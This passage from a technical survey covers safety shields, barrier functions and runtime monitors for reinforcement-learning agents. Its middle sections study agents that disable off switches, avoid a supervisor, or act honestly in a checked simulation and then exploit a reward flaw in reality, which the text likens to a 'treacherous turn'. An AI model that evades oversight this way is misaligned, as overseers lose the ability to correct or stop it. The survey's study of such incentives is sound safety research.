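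To avoid such false alarms, engineers measured when pilots would pull up from a dive. They concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. They therefore accepted small margins and some gaps in protection so that pilots would leave the system on.

Auto GCAS shows that a simple backup can work for years in real aircraft, but its main controller is a trained pilot who rarely needs help. A learned policy might trigger the backup much more often, and in situations no pilot would enter.

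*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most safety filters for vehicles check whether the next manoeuvre is safe, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission afterwards.

### Control barrier functions

A backup controller that only brakes at full force stops the car abruptly. A *control barrier function* allows a gentler correction. It assigns each state *x* a number *h*(*x*) that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the car, a suitable choice is the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop:

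*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*

At present, *h* = 40 − 32.4 = 7.6 m. The car stays safe as long as *h* never falls below zero. To ensure this, the controller must always satisfy the inequality

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*,

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The safety margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to its current size. In the worst permitted case it shrinks exponentially, as *h*(0)e^(−γ*t*), which never reaches zero.

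A filter then makes the smallest correction that satisfies the inequality. If the learned policy proposes an action *u*₀, the filter chooses the permitted action *u* that minimises (*u* − *u*₀)². For many systems this is a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly at every step.

For the car, *u* is the acceleration, and the inequality becomes *u* ≤ *b*(γ*h*/*v* − 1). With γ = 1 per second, the upper limit is 5 × (7.6/18 − 1), or about −2.9 m/s². If the learned policy outputs zero acceleration, the filter brakes at 2.9 m/s² instead of the full 5 m/s². If the policy outputs braking at 4 m/s², the filter changes nothing. The limit approaches full braking as the margin approaches zero.

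The proof requires the inequality to hold at every instant, but the car's controller acts only once a second. With γ = 2, the filter initially requires braking at 0.8 m/s². If the car brakes at that rate for one second, it will be 22.4 m from the obstacle and need 29.7 m to stop. The guarantee then fails even though the filter solved its problem correctly. To prevent this, the designer can make the controller act more often or add a margin for the delay.

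The function *h* must also suit the system. Distance alone would not work for the car, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. Hobbs and colleagues note that large safe regions are hard to find for systems with many variables, and that available methods may find a region much smaller than the true one.

Robotics researchers have used such filters for walking robots, exoskeletons and lane keeping. The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets people control a swarm of real robots remotely, uses one to keep the robots from colliding, so nobody has to verify each user's code.

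### Monitors backed by a theorem prover

The calculations for the car used particular speeds and distances. A theorem prover can establish that a rule holds for all of them at once. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, use a prover called KeYmaera X, which handles systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. A typical theorem has the form

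*init* → [(*ctrl*; *plant*)\*] *safe*.

Here *ctrl* describes the actions the controller may choose, and *plant* contains the equations of motion. The formula means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies *init*, it will satisfy *safe* however many times the controller acts and the system moves.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the example of a train that must stop before a point *e*. The train is at position *x* with speed *v*. It can brake at *B* or accelerate at *A*, and it chooses again after at most *T* seconds. Braking is always allowed, but accelerating is allowed only if

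*x* + *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/2*B* ≤ *e*.

The first three terms give the train's position after it has accelerated for *T* seconds, and the last term is the distance it would then need to stop. With the car's numbers, accelerating at 2 m/s² for one second requires 19 + 40 = 59 m. Only 40 m are available, so the monitor blocks the acceleration.

The proof relies on an *invariant*, a condition that remains true after every step. The invariant is *x* + *v*²/2*B* ≤ *e*, which means the train can still stop in time. When the train brakes, *x* increases by exactly as much as the stopping distance decreases, so the left side doesn't change. When it accelerates, the condition above keeps the invariant true.

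Software turns the proven controller into a monitor that evaluates a short formula before each action. The learner may choose any action that passes. The proof covers every possible speed and position, without the approximation a shield introduces when it divides them into cells. But a person has to write the equations and find the invariant, and may have to guide the prover.

### Justified speculative control

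Fulton and Platzer's method, *justified speculative control*, adds a second monitor that compares the system's actual motion with the equations that model it. While the two match, the learner can choose only among actions proven safe. If they differ, the learner may choose any action. They consider this justified because the equations behind the restrictions have turned out to be wrong.

Game-based shields also lose their guarantee when the environment model fails. Here, though, the restrictions return as soon as the motion matches the equations again. This doesn't restore the proof, because by then the car may be too close to another vehicle to stop.

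They tested the method on a simulated cruise control that had to follow another car. After 100,000 training steps, they tried each policy from 12,848 starting positions:

| | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With the monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |

The monitors prevented every crash, as the theorem guarantees. But the car fell too far behind from 96% of the starting positions, so it was not very useful as cruise control.

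In a second test, a random disturbance that the equations didn't allow for moved the two cars closer together in 5% of steps. The learner with monitors crashed from five starting positions, and the ordinary learner from 10,561. The theorem doesn't cover this case, but the result is encouraging. A version that also rewarded the learner for returning to states that fit the equations did slightly better when disturbances were frequent, crashing from 34 positions instead of 41 when the chance of a disturbance was 50%.

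### Proofs with unknown quantities

A designer who doesn't know how well a car brakes has to assume the weakest braking it might have. If that is 3 m/s², the monitor must allow 54 m to stop from 18 m/s. If measurements later show that the car brakes at 4.5 m/s² or more, 36 m is enough.

Feng and colleagues prove the safety of a whole family of such systems in advance. Their formulas contain bounds on unknown quantities such as braking strength or the slope of a track, and the shield tightens these bounds as measurements arrive. The proof requires that tightening the bounds never turns a safe state into an unsafe one.

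The measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designer sets a total risk budget, and every update uses part of it. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stop improving, but the existing ones still protect the agent.

A second learned policy decides when to use the budget and which measurements to combine. It doesn't receive the measured values, because it could otherwise select only the favourable ones and make a dangerous action look safe. A bad choice therefore wastes the budget but doesn't invalidate the proof.

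Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of any violation is at most the total budget, provided the real system belongs to the family and its measurement errors follow the stated distribution. For most tasks in their experiments, they allowed a risk of one in ten million per episode, which adds up to one in a thousand over 10,000 training episodes.

One task was to avoid another aircraft that might or might not also be trying to avoid a collision. Without a shield, the learner averaged 987 crashes in training and 25 in later tests, compared with none with a shield. A fixed shield lowered the reward from 6.7 to 4.5, while one that updated its bounds lowered it only to 6.6.

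In another task, a robot had to cross a river at night by a bridge whose position it didn't know. It never learned to cross with a fixed shield, but with an adaptive one it learned to approach the river, turn on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. In these experiments, the shield and its updates added at most 15% to the computation during training.

### Learned policies and verifiable programs

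The methods so far use a backup or a formula that someone designed before training. REVEL, which Anderson, Verma and colleagues introduced in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), improves the backup along with the learned policy. It repeats three steps:

1. **Lift:** it combines a neural network with a small verified program. The network acts when its action is provably safe, and the program acts otherwise.
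2. **Update:** it trains the network by ordinary reinforcement learning, while the program protects it.
3. **Project:** it looks for a new program that imitates the improved combination as closely as possible and that a verifier can prove safe. This program is the starting point for the next round.

The projection is useful because small programs are much easier to verify than neural networks. A very cautious fixed backup keeps blocking good actions, however much the network improves. But in REVEL, the next program can copy some of what the network has learned and so allow more of those actions.

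REVEL's guarantee covers training as well as later use, because the verifier checks each program before it protects the network. The guarantee no longer holds if the environment behaves in a way the verifier's description doesn't allow. The projection can also lose good behaviour, since a small program may not be able to imitate a complicated policy.

### Safety as part of the learner's probabilities

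Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, put the rule inside the policy itself. The designer writes logical rules about which situations are dangerous, and sensors supply probabilities for the facts in them. The shield combines these to calculate how likely each action is to be safe, then changes the policy's probabilities accordingly:

π⁺(*a* | *s*) = π(*a* | *s*) × P(safe | *s*, *a*) / P(safe | *s*)

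Here π is the original policy, π⁺ is the shielded one, and P(safe | *s*) is the original policy's overall probability of acting safely.

Suppose the car's camera gives an 80% probability of an obstacle ahead. Braking is certain to be safe, and keeping the same speed is safe with probability 0.2. If the original policy brakes with probability 0.25, its overall probability of acting safely is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. The shielded policy brakes with probability 0.25 × 1/0.4 = 0.625. The risk of acting unsafely falls from 60% to 30%.

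The calculation is differentiable, so a small change in the policy's probabilities produces a small, computable change in the result. Training can therefore adjust the neural network through the shield and reward it directly for being safer. A conventional shield that only marks each action as allowed or blocked doesn't provide this information. This design can also use uncertain sensor readings, whereas a conventional shield needs a definite state or a list of possible ones.

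Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original one, according to the probabilities that the rules produce, but their proof doesn't set a limit on the risk. In the example, the car still keeps its speed with probability 0.375. The shield rules out an action only if that action has no chance of being safe.

### Restraining bolts

A *restraining bolt* influences a learning agent through rewards. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) takes the name from a device that controls robots in *Star Wars*. The designer writes rules in a temporal logic for finite runs and attaches a reward to each. An automaton tracks the run, as in a shield, but instead of blocking actions, it sends the learner these rewards and the automaton's current state.

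The bolt can have its own sensors. In one example, a robot serves drinks at a party and must not give alcohol to minors. The robot's description of the world doesn't include the guests' ages, but the bolt can detect them. The robot learns to behave correctly from the rewards and the automaton's state, without any change to its sensors.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the combined problem is an ordinary MDP, so standard learning algorithms can solve it. The proof covers the total reward but doesn't establish that the agent keeps the rules. Könighofer and colleagues classify the restraining bolt as a reward-shaping method. It therefore has the same weaknesses as the crash penalty in the first section, during training and afterwards.

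### Normative supervisors

Legal and ethical rules often have exceptions and can conflict with each other. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) handles such rules with a *deontic* logic, which expresses obligations, prohibitions and permissions. The logic is also *defeasible*, meaning a stronger rule can override a weaker one. For example, a driver must not cross a solid line, but may if a police officer tells them to.

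Before each action, the supervisor translates the current situation into logical facts. A theorem prover then works out which actions comply with the rules, and the learner chooses among them. If no action complies, the supervisor permits those that violate the rules least. Neufeld and colleagues demonstrated this with a "vegan" version of *Pac-Man* in which the player must not eat ghosts.

The rules are separate from the learned policy, so people can read and change them without retraining it. The prover can also show which rule made an action forbidden. But this kind of supervisor checks only the present action, not whether the agent will be able to comply later. With only the rule "do not hit the obstacle", it would let the car keep its speed at 40 m from the obstacle, because this causes no collision in the next second, and the car would then be unable to stop in time. A designer could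 add a rule about stopping distance, but someone would first have to work it out, whereas a shield's algorithm does this automatically.

### Which designs enforce a rule?

A design enforces a rule if its guarantee holds whatever the learner proposes. If a program written to hit the obstacle replaced the learned policy, backup controllers, barrier filters and theorem-proved monitors would still stop the car, as long as their assumptions were correct. A probabilistic logic shield might not, because if the program always chose to keep its speed, and this had even a small chance of being safe, the formula would leave that action's probability at 1. A restraining bolt would have no effect, because the program would not respond to the reward.

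| Design | Where the rule sits | When the guarantee lapses | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup controller | In a switch after the policy | The backup or the predictions are wrong | Enforces |
| Control barrier function | In a filter after the policy | The equations are wrong or the controller acts too slowly | Enforces |
| Theorem-proved monitor | In a formula that limits the choices | The system doesn't fit the equations | Enforces |
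| REVEL | In a program that changes during training | The environment description is wrong | Enforces |
| Normative supervisor | In a rule base that limits the choices | The facts are wrong or no action complies | Enforces for the present action only |
| Probabilistic logic shield | In the policy's probabilities | It sets no fixed limit on risk | Usually encourages |
| Restraining bolt | In the reward | It never guarantees that the agent keeps the rule | Encourages |

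## How does a learner respond to being overruled?

When a shield replaces an action, the learner observes the result of an action it did not select. This can make its task easier or harder to learn. It can also create an incentive for the learner to avoid further corrections, for example by switching the shield off.

### Why learning still converges

Much of the theory concerns *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) for every state *s* and action *a*. The estimate is the return the agent expects if it takes action *a* now and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards

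*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action *a*′ in the next state *s*′. In a finite MDP, the estimates converge to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and makes smaller and smaller adjustments.

The proof assumes that each action in a given state leads to the next states with fixed probabilities. A shield can replace the action a learner proposes, so Alshiekh and colleagues preserve this assumption by treating the shield and the environment together as one larger MDP. Each of its states combines a state of the environment with a state of the shield. Its actions are the learner's proposals, and its transitions describe what happens after any correction. If the shield always changes a drone's proposal from east to north beside a certain building, then proposing east is a second way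 to fly north from that cell. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs therefore converges here too.

This argument has two conditions. First, the shield must correct actions by a fixed rule. It may pick a replacement at random, but the probabilities must not change over time. Some shields in earlier sections tighten or relax their limits as data arrive, so the argument covers them only once those limits stop changing.

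Second, the learner generally has to observe the shield's state. Under the bomb rule from the first section, the shield lets the robot stay on a bomb for two steps and blocks a third. If the robot observes only its cell, the same proposed action sometimes keeps it there and sometimes moves it away, and nothing it observes distinguishes the two cases. For a rule such as "never crash", the robot's position may be enough.

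The learner converges to the best policy for the shielded environment. If the shield blocks harmless actions, this policy may earn less reward than the best safe policy. The convergence proof doesn't give an upper bound on how long convergence takes.

### Which action gets the credit?

Suppose the drone proposes east, a post-shield sends it north, and it receives a reward for getting closer to the address. If the learner credits this reward to east alone, it learns nothing about north. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend crediting the action that the shield chose. A pre-shield avoids this problem because the learner picks the action that runs.

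The learner must still decide what reward to record for east. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options. One is to give east a negative reward, so that the drone learns to avoid it without ever hitting the building. The other is to give east the same reward as north. The second option is accurate while the shield is on, since the drone goes north whichever of the two it proposes.

The shield has to stay on after training in either case. If east and north receive the same rewards, the final policy may choose either, and the drone will crash if it goes east without the shield. Even with punishment, the final policy can still include unsafe actions, because in a cell the drone rarely visits, it may never have proposed the unsafe action and been punished for it.

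The learner could also record nothing for east, but then the estimate for east stays at its starting value. If that value is 0 and every other action in the cell has a negative estimate, the drone will keep proposing east.

A learner that submits a ranking of several actions can learn more from each correction. If it ranks three actions and all are unsafe, it can make four updates in a single step, one for each of those actions and one for the replacement.

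### Does a shield make learning faster?

In the first experiments with shielded learners, Alshiekh and colleagues found that shields usually sped up learning. Two standard algorithms learned the best way to run the water tank with or without a shield, but learned it much faster with one. Shields also sped up learning in the simulated car experiment.

Punishing a learner for proposing unsafe actions did not always help. In a 15-by-9 grid where another robot circled the centre, the only learner to find the best path was one that submitted three ranked actions and received no punishment for the rejected ones. Learners that submitted one action or were punished settled for worse paths. The test problems were all small.

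The two-drone demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues in 2025 showed a similar speed-up with a pre-shield and a neural network trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm.

Shields help most when rewards are rare and accidents end the attempt early. Carr and colleagues tested an agent that moved at random in a maze of hidden traps. Without a shield, it crashed after about 12 steps on average. With one, it could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps on average. A shielded, untrained agent therefore receives the reward for reaching the exit from the start of training, while an unshielded one mostly receives penalties.

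The shield made little difference in another task, where the agent had to reach a door while evading a faster robot. An agent moving at random reached the door in about 1% of attempts without a shield and 8% with one, so most shielded attempts still ended without a reward. The shield also mainly blocked moves that were very unlikely to cause a collision, so an unshielded learner would rarely collide when making them.

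A shield can also slow learning. Könighofer and colleagues explain that visiting unsafe states can teach a learner about its task, and that a strict shield may keep it from exploring enough to find the best policy. In their windy delivery world, the drone learned more slowly when its shield allowed no risk. The hopping robot in the previous section is an extreme case, because its learned policy never controlled the robot.

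If a post-shield replaces unsafe actions with arbitrary safe ones, the learner may spend much of its training on actions that are useless for its task.

### What happens when the shield comes off?

Carr and colleagues trained learners with a pre-shield for 1,000 episodes, then removed it and continued to 5,000. When they removed it suddenly, the learners broke the rules in an average of 1,867 of the 4,000 unshielded training episodes, or almost half, and another 502 times after training. A learner that never had a shield broke the rules in about 63% of its training episodes, so early shielding helped only modestly.

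The likely reason is that a learner with a pre-shield never tries unsafe actions, so it has no evidence that they are bad.

Violations almost disappeared when the probability that the shield was active fell slowly from 1 to 0. The learner occasionally took a forbidden action and received the penalty, while the shield still protected it most of the time.

The learner still had to cause some accidents to learn this way. Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield when it is too cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical to safety. Removal may also make the final policy easier to verify, because the analysis can leave out the shield. Penalizing the learner for proposals that a post-shield rejects could teach a similar lesson without accidents, although it wouldn't guarantee a safe policy either.

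### Can interruptions change what a robot wants to do?

The correctness theorem holds even for a learner that tries to get around its shield, as long as the environment model includes everything the learner can do. But a real system may have features the model leaves out, such as a switch that turns the shield off. It then matters whether training gives the learner a reason to use that switch.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for fetching to 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors. By intervening to keep the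 robot dry, the person has unintentionally changed its task.

Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy, instead of an event in its environment. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if it eventually acts as though nobody will interrupt it again. The warehouse robot would then keep going outside, and people could keep bringing it in when it rained.

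"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning can still learn the policy that would be best without interruptions, if the agent continues to explore. Interruptions must therefore sometimes fail, because a robot that always has to stop at the same point can't learn what lies beyond it. The probability of failure may shrink towards zero, but not too quickly. Suppose that on the *n*th visit to a state, the agent explores with probability *c*/√*n* and an interruption fails with probability *c*′/√*n*, where *c* and *c*′ are constants. Both happen with probability *cc*′/*n*. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent still tries every action infinitely often, even though interruptions become almost certain to succeed.

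An agent that finds the most rewarding policy given the interruptions is not always safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a two-state example. The policy that is best without interruptions would then earn a return of 2, but it earns at most 1.75 when interruptions succeed at least half the time. The agent therefore stays in the state where nobody interrupts it, which earns 1.8.

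### Modified-action MDPs

Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended this analysis to many kinds of override in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. A *modified-action MDP* is an ordinary MDP with an extra function, P(*a* | π, *s*), which gives the probability that action *a* runs in state *s* when the learner's policy is π. Without overrides, this is the probability that the policy chooses *a*. The function can describe a shield, a person with a stop button or a damaged motor. Because it can depend on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who simulates the agent in one situation before allowing it to act in another.

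A learner could avoid overrides in two ways. It could move to states where they are less common, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. It could also change its proposals, or its behaviour elsewhere, so that they don't trigger an override. Langlois and Everitt compare four objectives and show that training may encourage both, one or neither, depending on what the algorithm computes.

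Reward maximisation means finding the policy that earns the highest total reward in practice. Evolution strategies search for it by testing many policies and varying the best ones. Overrides affect that total, so the learner has an incentive to avoid them.

**Bellman optimality** is the objective of Q-learning. The correct estimates satisfy

Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + γ E[max Q(*s*′, *a*′)],

where R is the reward, E is the average over possible next states, and *a* is the action that actually runs. The function P doesn't appear in this equation, so overrides don't change the solution. The learner ends up with the best policy for a world without overrides and has no reason to avoid them.

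The other two objectives come from an algorithm called *Sarsa*, which uses the value of the next action instead of the maximum:

Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + γ E[Q(*s*′, *a*′)].

When overrides are possible, "the next action" has two meanings. For the **virtual policy value**, *a*′ is the action the learner's policy would choose. P is again absent, and the learner ignores overrides just as a Q-learner does. For the **empirical policy value**, *a*′ is the action that runs after any override. Future overrides lower the value of a state, so the learner has an incentive to avoid them. But it still chooses its present action as though that action were certain to run, so it has no incentive to disguise its proposal.

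Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to these solutions if every action runs in every state infinitely often. Empirical Sarsa also converges if its equations have a solution, but sometimes they have none.

### A switch that disables the override

Suppose an agent is one step away from a door, and going through it earns a reward of 10. Half the time, an override stops the agent at the door and ends the attempt with no reward. Before walking to the door, the agent can press a switch that disables the override, but pressing it reduces the agent's total reward by 1. Rewards are not discounted.

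| Learner | Value of walking on | Value of pressing the switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 10 − 1 = 9 | press |
| Empirical Sarsa | 5 | 9 | press |
| Q-learning | 10 | 9 | walk on |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | 9 | walk on |

The Q-learner arrives at 10 because it keeps separate estimates for "go" and "stop" at the door. When the override replaces "go" with "stop", the learner records the reward of 0 under "stop". Its estimate for "go" therefore uses only the attempts in which "go" ran, all of which earned 10. One step earlier, it values walking on at 10, the larger of the two estimates.

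The learner is wrong about what will happen, since walking on earns 5 on average. The designer benefits from this mistake because it leads the learner to leave the switch alone.

The result depends on what the learner records. If it records the 0 under the action it proposed, "go", its estimate for "go" falls to 5, below the 9 for pressing the switch. Langlois and Everitt explain that recording the original proposal makes the override part of the environment, so a Q-learner takes it into account.

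Their reasoning also applies to shields, though they do not discuss this. Both ways of crediting a rejected proposal described earlier lead the learner to press the switch, because they record a reward or punishment under the original action. With the same reward for both actions, "go" is worth 5. With a punishment of −1 for each rejected proposal, "go" is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5. Crediting only the action that ran avoids this, at least when the override is occasional.

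The convergence argument for shields counts the shield as part of the environment, so the learner converges to the best policy given the shield. If the environment also contains a switch that disables the shield, and pressing it increases the learner's total reward, the best policy includes pressing it. A designer may therefore have to choose between a learner that adapts well to its shield and one that has no incentive to disable it.

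### Does this indifference extend to pre-shields?

The equations suggest that it usually doesn't. With a pre-shield, the learner can choose only from the allowed actions, so its estimate for the next state normally uses the maximum over those actions:

Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + γ E[max Q(*s*′, *a*′) over allowed *a*′].

The shield's restrictions now affect the learner's value estimates. Suppose a pre-shield removes "go" from the list of available actions on half of the agent's visits to the door. Walking on is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the Q-learner presses the switch.

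If a designer let the maximum include forbidden actions, the learner would use what it had learned about "go" on other visits, and walking on would again be worth 10. This works only if the learner has been able to try the action at some point.

Most shields block a dangerous action every time, which causes a problem for post-shields too. Suppose the shield always stops the agent at the door. "Go" never runs there while the shield is on, so its estimated value stays where it started, say at 0. If the agent tries the switch during exploration, it learns that it can then reach the goal. It compares 0 with 9 and presses the switch from then on. The proof of indifference doesn't apply, because it requires every action to run infinitely often. An occasional failure to stop the agent may be acceptable for a stop button in a warehouse, but with a shield it could cause the accident the shield exists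 to prevent.

These conclusions come from the equations, not from experiments. A neural network might also estimate the value of a blocked action from similar states, which would make its behaviour harder to predict. The minimum-interference theorem limits which actions a shield blocks, but not how much reward those actions would bring. Putting the switch out of the agent's reach, or including it in the environment model with a rule against pressing it, is therefore safer than relying on the learner's indifference.

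### Testing the four objectives

Langlois and Everitt tested their predictions in a small environment where an agent chooses whether to perform a task in simulation or in reality, and whether to complete it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. The honest option earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while the exploit earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent performs the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would use the exploit there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. The environment reverses the agent's choice of setting 10% of the time so that it experiences both.

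All 100 training runs of each algorithm led to the same policy:

| Learner | Setting it chooses | Action in simulation | Action it tries in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | honest | exploit | 2.7 |

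The averages follow from the rewards and the 10% chance of reversal. An agent that chose reality and was always honest would get 1.8.

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignored the supervisor and kept getting caught. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervisor by staying in the simulation. The evolution strategy found a policy that avoided the exploit in the simulation, so the supervisor did not stop it from using the exploit in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave. They argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because their behavior makes the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

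They also tried two grid worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless it first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. Some virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth between the two behaviours, probably because of the learning rate.

In the other grid world, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but afterwards a random move replaced its chosen action 90% of the time. The results were reversed here, with empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoiding the whisky and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drinking it. A learner that ignores a supervisor's overrides also ignores damage to its ability to act. The designer can avoid this by recording the original action when the whisky changes it and the action that ran when the supervisor does, but must know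 in advance which changes come from the whisky and which from the supervisor.

The four objectives don't cover every learning algorithm. In a further test, the environment tended to run whichever of three actions the policy made least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the action with the highest reward and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to propose the worst action most often, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, an early *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts the policy's probabilities directly, divided its proposals almost equally between the best two actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left a full account of its behaviour to later work. PPO is also a policy-gradient method, so their results for Q-learning don't show how the neural networks in many shielding experiments would respond to an off switch.

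### Learning and frozen policies

Langlois and Everitt describe these incentives with diagrams of cause and effect. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that one such diagram can fit two systems with different incentives if it leaves out how some parts of the system adapt to others. It also redraws the diagram of the modified-action MDP, because the original could suggest that the agent sees an override before it chooses. Langlois and Everitt's equations and experiments don't depend on the diagram.

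Kenton and colleagues distinguish a trained policy from the process that trained it. Once a policy stops learning, it usually can't adapt if the effects of its actions change, but retraining could produce a different policy. Adding a shield to a finished policy therefore doesn't teach it to look for a way around the shield. But if the policy learned to press an off switch during training, it may keep pressing the switch after training ends.

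## Which kinds of rule can an enforcement layer enforce at all?

Most of the guarantees so far concern rules such as "never crash", which an agent can only break at a definite moment. People also want agents to answer every customer eventually, treat similar customers alike and do no harm. A program that watches actions and intervenes can't enforce all of these, however good its environment model is. Computer security researchers worked out much of the theory before anyone built a shield, because firewalls and operating systems enforce rules in a similar way.

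### Safety and liveness

In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider treat a run as an infinite sequence of states; a run that ends repeats its last state forever. A rule is the set P of runs that satisfy it. Here σ is an infinite run, σᵢ is its first *i* states, α is any finite run and β is a continuation.

- P is a **safety property** if, for every σ outside P, there is an *i* such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β. Every violation has a finite beginning that nothing later can put right.
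- P is a **liveness property** if, for every α, there is a β such that αβ is in P. Whatever has happened so far, the run can still turn out well.

"Answer every request within five steps" is therefore a safety property, like the drone's 30-minute limit in the first section, while "answer every request eventually" is a liveness property, like delivery without a deadline.

Some rules are neither safety rules nor liveness rules. "Get approval eventually, and delete nothing before then" has a safety part (no deletion before approval) and a liveness part (approval comes eventually). Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule P about single runs splits in this way. The safety part allows a run if each of its finite beginnings has some continuation that satisfies P. The liveness part forbids only the runs that the safety part allows but that violate P, so a run satisfies both parts exactly when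 it satisfies P.

The liveness part is a liveness property because it allows at least one continuation of every finite run. If a finite run has a continuation in P, the liveness part allows that continuation. If it has none, the safety part forbids every continuation, so the liveness part allows them all.

### Monitors that can only halt a program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it observes a program's steps and halts the program just before a violation. The argument has three steps:

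1. The monitor observes one run, so its verdict can't depend on what the program might have done in other runs.
2. The monitor doesn't know what comes next, and the program may stop at any moment. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor must halt it, even if later steps would have put things right. It therefore also rejects every longer run that begins the same way.
3. The monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps, or it never acts at all.

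A rule that fits these conditions is a safety property, so a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties. In one of Schneider's examples, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything else before it delivers the service, but it can't make the program deliver, because the program can stop instead.

A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties by halting the program. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the program halts, so the wait can still exceed ten seconds. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it because a halted program takes no more steps, although the person waiting still isn't served.

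*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, much as Ramadge and Wonham separated controllable from uncontrollable events. A halting monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at an action it can prevent. "No login for three time units after a failure" passes this test because the violation is a login, but "Deliver within three time units of a request" fails because the violation is a tick of the clock, which the monitor can't prevent. An algorithm can decide whether a halting monitor can enforce a rule if a finite automaton can express that rule, but no algorithm can decide this in every case for rules that need a context-free grammar.

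### Monitors that hold actions back

Schneider thought replacing a forbidden step instead of halting the program would make no material difference. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, showed that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can also delay actions. They model such a monitor as an *edit automaton*, which can suppress the program's actions and insert actions of its own. The automaton makes each action appear to succeed but delays its effect until the run so far satisfies the rule. Then it releases everything it has held back, much as a database does when it commits a transaction.

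One example is the rule that a program must eventually perform an audit if it does anything at all. This is a liveness property, so a halting monitor can't enforce it. An edit automaton can enforce it without causing an audit, by holding back every action until the program performs one. If the program never does, none of its actions take effect, and a run in which nothing happens satisfies the rule.

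Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for every *renewal property*, provided doing nothing satisfies the rule and a program can check any finite run against it. A rule is a renewal property if an infinite run satisfies it exactly when infinitely many of the run's finite beginnings do. All safety properties and some liveness properties qualify.

An edit automaton cannot enforce the rule "close every file you open." A program that always opens its next file before closing the last one follows this rule, since it eventually closes every file. But after it starts, at least one file is always open. An edit automaton that waited until all files were closed before letting the program's actions through would block them forever.

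Many actions also can't be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't hold back an email if the program has to react to the reply. Similarly, a shield can't hold back a car's steering until the outcome of the journey is clear.

### What looking ahead adds

Schneider's analysis excludes mechanisms that have information about possible futures. An environment model supplies that information, so a shield with one may be able to enforce the delivery deadline that a halting monitor can't. Suppose delivery takes two time units. The shield can let the agent act freely for one time unit after a request and then, if delivery hasn't begun, replace the agent's next action with the start of delivery.

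The correctness theorem therefore covers deadlines too, even though a deadline is violated by the passing of time. In this example, the theorem requires an environment model that limits how long a delivery can take.

### Keeping a goal within reach

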